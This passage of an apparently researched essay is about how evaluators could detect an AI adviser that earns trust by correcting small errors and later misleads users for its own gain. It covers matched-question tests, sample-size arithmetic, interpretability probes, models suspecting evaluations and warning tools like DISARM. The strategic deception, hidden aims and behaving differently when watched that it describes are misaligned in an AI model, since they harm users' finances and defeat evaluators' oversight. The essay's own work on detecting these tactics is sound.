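Tests of manipulation look directly for harmful influence, so they might seem more likely to catch the bad recommendation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) reviews several. Researchers have collected examples of manipulative dialogue, recorded which tactics models use when told only to be persuasive, and given models hidden aims to see whether the models could change people's minds. In one experiment, models given hidden aims, but not told how to achieve them, steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

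In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released a test called RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers five languages and both text and speech. The finance director always knew that her adviser was an AI, so honesty on this point would not have protected her.

Few tests last longer than one conversation. Kumarage and colleagues used single exchanges, and Abdulhai and colleagues measured what a listener believed at the beginning and end of one dialogue. Klem and Peters describe a 20-turn test, which is also a single conversation. Gressel and colleagues' scam experiment lasted a week, and Ibrahim and colleagues' study lasted three weeks, but neither had an adviser earn trust by correcting people and then use that trust to mislead them.

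A short test ends before a strategic adviser would exploit the trust it gained by disagreeing. It also removes the adviser's reason to build that trust, so the adviser may not bother to correct anyone. The evaluator might then record mild sycophancy and recommend training against it.

Most researchers also test a different product from the one people use. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which reached the models mainly through developer APIs. Consumer apps add their own instructions and sometimes a memory of past conversations. Klem and Peters sent the same questions both ways and generally found more sycophancy in the apps, but DeepSeek's model cleared both sides of a quarrel less often in the app (43% of the time) than through the API (82%). Even in the apps, they started a new conversation for every question, so they did not test how a model behaves when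 it has a memory of past conversations with the user.

### A matched-question test

A better test would show a model the same mistake under different circumstances, changing one at a time. Such a test might use the finance director's accounts.

1. Choose mistakes with a known right answer. Keep only those that the model finds every time when it is simply asked to check the figures, so that ignorance isn't confused with silence.
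2. Put each mistake into a message from a user who believes that her figures are right. Add an equal number of messages in which they really are right, to expose a model that objects to everything.
3. Change the stakes without changing the sums. One version of a ledger could be in dollars and another in thousands of dollars.
4. Change whether the model has an interest in the mistake. In both versions, its instructions tell it to win business for a supplier. In one, that is the supplier whose invoice the user has counted twice, and in the other it is an unrelated firm.
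5. Change whether the model will have a later chance to persuade her. One version says that it will recommend an investment for the cash reserve next week. The other says that it will fill in a tax return from the same accounts.
6. Run each version in a new conversation. Have graders who can't see which version it was record whether the model pointed out the mistake.

The table shows what two kinds of adviser should do.

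| What changes | Honest adviser | Strategic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes rise | May check more carefully | Depends on its interest |
| It gains from the mistake | No change | Corrects less |
| It will have a later chance to persuade | No change | Corrects more |

A difference between high and low stakes is weak evidence of the tactic on its own, because a conscientious bookkeeper would also take more care over a larger sum. Differences in the other two rows are stronger evidence, because an honest adviser has no reason to base its decision to mention an invoice on a supplier's profits or next week's agenda.

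The number of conversations needed depends on how large a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If the model corrects the mistake with probability p₁ in one version and p₂ in the other, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that a model corrects people 60% of the time when it expects to advise on the reserve and 45% of the time when it expects to do the tax return. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 conversations for each version. If the rates were 60% and 55%, it would take about 1,530.

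Three circumstances with two settings each make eight combinations. An evaluator could spread 340 conversations evenly over all eight, and each setting would still appear in 170, enough to detect a 15-point effect of any one circumstance. But a careful opportunist might let mistakes pass only when it had an interest and a lot of money was at stake. Detecting whether having an interest had a 15-point larger effect at high stakes than at low stakes would take four times as many conversations, or about 1,360.

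Using the same mistakes in both versions can reduce the number needed. Suppose that, out of every 100 mistakes, the model corrects 40 in both versions, 20 only when it expects to advise on the reserve, 5 only when it expects to do the tax return, and 35 in neither. The correction rates are still 60% and 45%, but about 85 mistakes, each shown in both versions, would be enough. The mistakes should all be different, because asking about one invoice 85 times would show little about how the model treats other mistakes.

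This test would detect a plan to gain trust more easily than a habit that does the same damage. A model that had merely learned to fix small errors and sound sure about investments would correct the invoice equally often in every version. To detect that habit, evaluators would also have to test the model's recommendation, using an invented investment with faults they had planted. They could then see whether the model pointed out those faults as reliably as it pointed out ledger errors, and whether it did so less often when it stood to gain.

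### Innocent explanations

Evaluators who compare different questions from existing collections, instead of varying the stakes within the same question, can easily see strategic behavior where there is none, because high-stakes questions tend to be harder. Suppose that a model corrects 90% of easy mistakes and 50% of hard ones, whatever the stakes. If 80% of the low-stakes questions are easy but only 30% of the high-stakes ones are, the model will correct 82% of mistakes at low stakes and 62% at high stakes. A model that deliberately let more mistakes pass when the stakes were high could produce the same gap.

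Training could also produce such a gap without giving the model any aim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in votes from Chatbot Arena, people's preference for the more agreeable answer grew from 7.8 percentage points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. A model might therefore learn to agree more or less as the stakes rise, depending on which set of judgments it was trained on.

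Another innocent explanation for silence about the supplier's invoice is that the model was following instructions. If a developer tells a model to win business for a supplier, the model may avoid embarrassing that supplier. The finance director still loses money, but the developer can fix the problem by changing the instructions. An evaluator could add a version in which silence benefits the model itself, for instance because the mistake hides that the company spends more on the AI adviser than the adviser saves it.

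An honest adviser might also take more care over the ledger if it expected to advise on the reserve next week, because that advice depends on accurate accounts. The comparison is therefore with a tax return, which needs the same accounts but gives the model nothing to recommend. Both messages should mention the size of the reserve. Otherwise one would seem to involve more money, and the evaluator would be changing the stakes as well.

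Small changes in wording can have large effects when the model is unsure of its answer. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own answers were split than when they always agreed. Evaluators can limit this effect by keeping only mistakes that the model reliably finds and writing each version in several ways.

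A grading model can introduce errors. Yu and Rau found that language models ranked replies by sycophancy in the same order as people did but used the scale differently. If the grader were stricter about replies concerning large sums, the grades would differ between large and small sums even if the adviser's behavior did not. Having people grade a sample with the sums and suppliers blacked out would reveal this.

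### What a model writes and what goes on inside it

Correction rates can show that a model's candour depends on its prospects, but not why. Evaluators can look for an explanation in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

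Testers at UK AISI see a similar trend. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on tests of new models before release, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

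Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions and a user's wrong opinion. The models adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time on average. The researchers then worked out which answer two of the models favoured at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the user's answer at about the nineteenth layer. When the user gave no opinion, it came to favour the correct answer in the later layers.

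The same technique might show whether the finance director's adviser had detected an error without mentioning it, which would be harder to excuse than missing the error. But Llama never strongly favoured the correct answer once it was given the user's opinion. It could evidently give a flattering answer without withholding a better one, so an evaluator who found no hidden correction could not conclude that the model had been answering as well as it could.

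A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a property in a model's internal activity. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used probes to find the parts of two small Gemma models most closely tied to sycophancy, and retraining only those parts made the models less sycophantic on several tests. Probes learn from labelled examples, which are plentiful for sycophancy, but nobody has examples of strategic disagreement from a deployed model. Researchers would have to train a model to do it, and a probe that worked on that model might have learned the model's peculiarities rather than general signs of strategic disagreement.

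Other tools don't require researchers to specify what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

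If a description of the adviser's activity mentioned the cash reserve while the adviser was correcting an invoice, an evaluator would have good reason to investigate, but not proof. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods. An honest adviser might also have the reserve in mind, or be thinking about how the director will take the news. A difference between the versions of the matched test would be stronger evidence, if thoughts of the director's future trust appeared only when the adviser had something to sell her.

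Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way of listing the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, but ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Anthropic already monitors its models in production with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

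A monitor that reads every conversation has to be very accurate if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves strategic disagreement, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. The monitor could still help researchers choose which conversations to examine more closely, or compare one model with another.

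### Models that suspect a test

The matched test assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would with a real finance director, which is getting harder to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this and still behave as normal.

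Good results are weaker evidence than bad ones when a model may suspect it is being tested. If the model corrects people more when it expects to sell them something, it has shown a troubling pattern despite any suspicion. If it corrects them at the same rate in every version of the test, it may be honest, or it may be behaving well because it thinks it is being watched. Højmark and colleagues found that a model can learn to suit its grader, so the second possibility is more than theoretical.

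Suspicion of being tested could also create a false alarm. A message about a double-counted invoice looks like ordinary work, but one that adds a favoured supplier and a large cash reserve may read like a test of character. If a model became more scrupulous whenever it suspected a test, it would make more corrections in the version with those added details, for reasons unrelated to the user's trust. Evaluators should therefore record how often a model seems to suspect a test in each version, and be wary of comparisons where the rates differ.

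### Records of real conversations

Companies that run AI systems have records of what their models say to real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some, users seemed to have sent personal messages exactly as the AI wrote them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and users rated conversations higher when the potential for such distortion was greater.

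If strategic disagreement worked, the result would look something like users deferring to an adviser they liked. An honest adviser that had earned their confidence would produce the same result. A company can therefore use a count of deferential conversations to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the deference was deserved.

For the first eight months, the finance director's records would contain only the errors that her adviser chose to mention. To find the rest, someone has to go through the accounts again. Suppose the adviser reported 80 errors in a set of ledgers, an auditor who hadn't seen its reports found 50, and 40 were on both lists. The auditor found half of the adviser's 80 errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors. There would then be about 100 in total, and the adviser would have left out about 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how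 many fish are in a lake.

The estimate assumes that errors the adviser finds hard to spot are not also harder for the auditor to spot. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the true total is higher. But the evaluator can still examine the 10 errors that only the auditor found. If eight of them favoured one supplier, compared with only a tenth of the errors the adviser reported, carelessness would be a poor explanation for the adviser's omissions.

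Rechecking the ledger can't settle whether the recommendation in the ninth month was honest, because nobody knew that day whether the investment would fail, so there was nothing to check the advice against. A grading model that read the conversation would have no more information than the adviser had, and might find the argument as convincing as the finance director did.

A company could partly solve this problem by waiting for the results of many investments, then comparing recommendations that benefited the adviser or its developer with those that benefited neither. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second failed, about 290 recommendations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, around 87 clients in the first group would have lost money. The comparison could also be misleading, because the investments that pay the highest commissions may be riskier,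 and an honest adviser might have recommended them to clients who wanted risk.

A single company's records also cover only part of a person's life. If the finance director never reports back to the adviser, the conversation ends with the recommendation, whether she moved the money or her bank talked her out of it.

### Warnings during the conversation

If evaluators can't catch the tactic before a model's release, a warning might still help users resist it. Smith and colleagues built a tool called DISARM that reads an AI's messages during a conversation, labels manipulative tactics such as flattery or false urgency, and explains what the AI may be trying to achieve. They tested it with 488 people who sought advice from a language model that had a harmful hidden aim. People who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards that aim than people who didn't. They also judged the adviser less reliable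 and less well-intentioned.

The tool would have had little to label in the finance director's first eight months, because a true statement about an invoice contains no flattery or urgency. DISARM tracks tactics over a whole conversation, but a count of zero after eight months would only have made the adviser look better.

Smith and colleagues also knew the adviser had a hidden aim, because they had given it one. Every participant talked to a manipulative adviser, so the study doesn't show how often the tool would warn people about an honest one, or whether they would then ignore good advice. The researchers name indiscriminate distrust as a danger. If a warning made the finance director ignore the adviser's corrections, her company would lose money every month.

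How a warning looks affects whether people read it. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, labels attached to individual messages worked well. One participant had felt that the AI was pushing but hadn't known how until they read the label. People rarely opened a panel that listed every tactic so far, and found the amount of information overwhelming.

For strategic disagreement, a short notice about the adviser's record might be more useful than a label on its language. When the adviser recommended the investment vehicle, the notice could show that the adviser had been right about 160 accounting entries but had no record on investments, and it could also show who would earn a commission. The finance director would only have to notice that everything she knew about the adviser came from invoices, rather than decide whether she was being manipulated.
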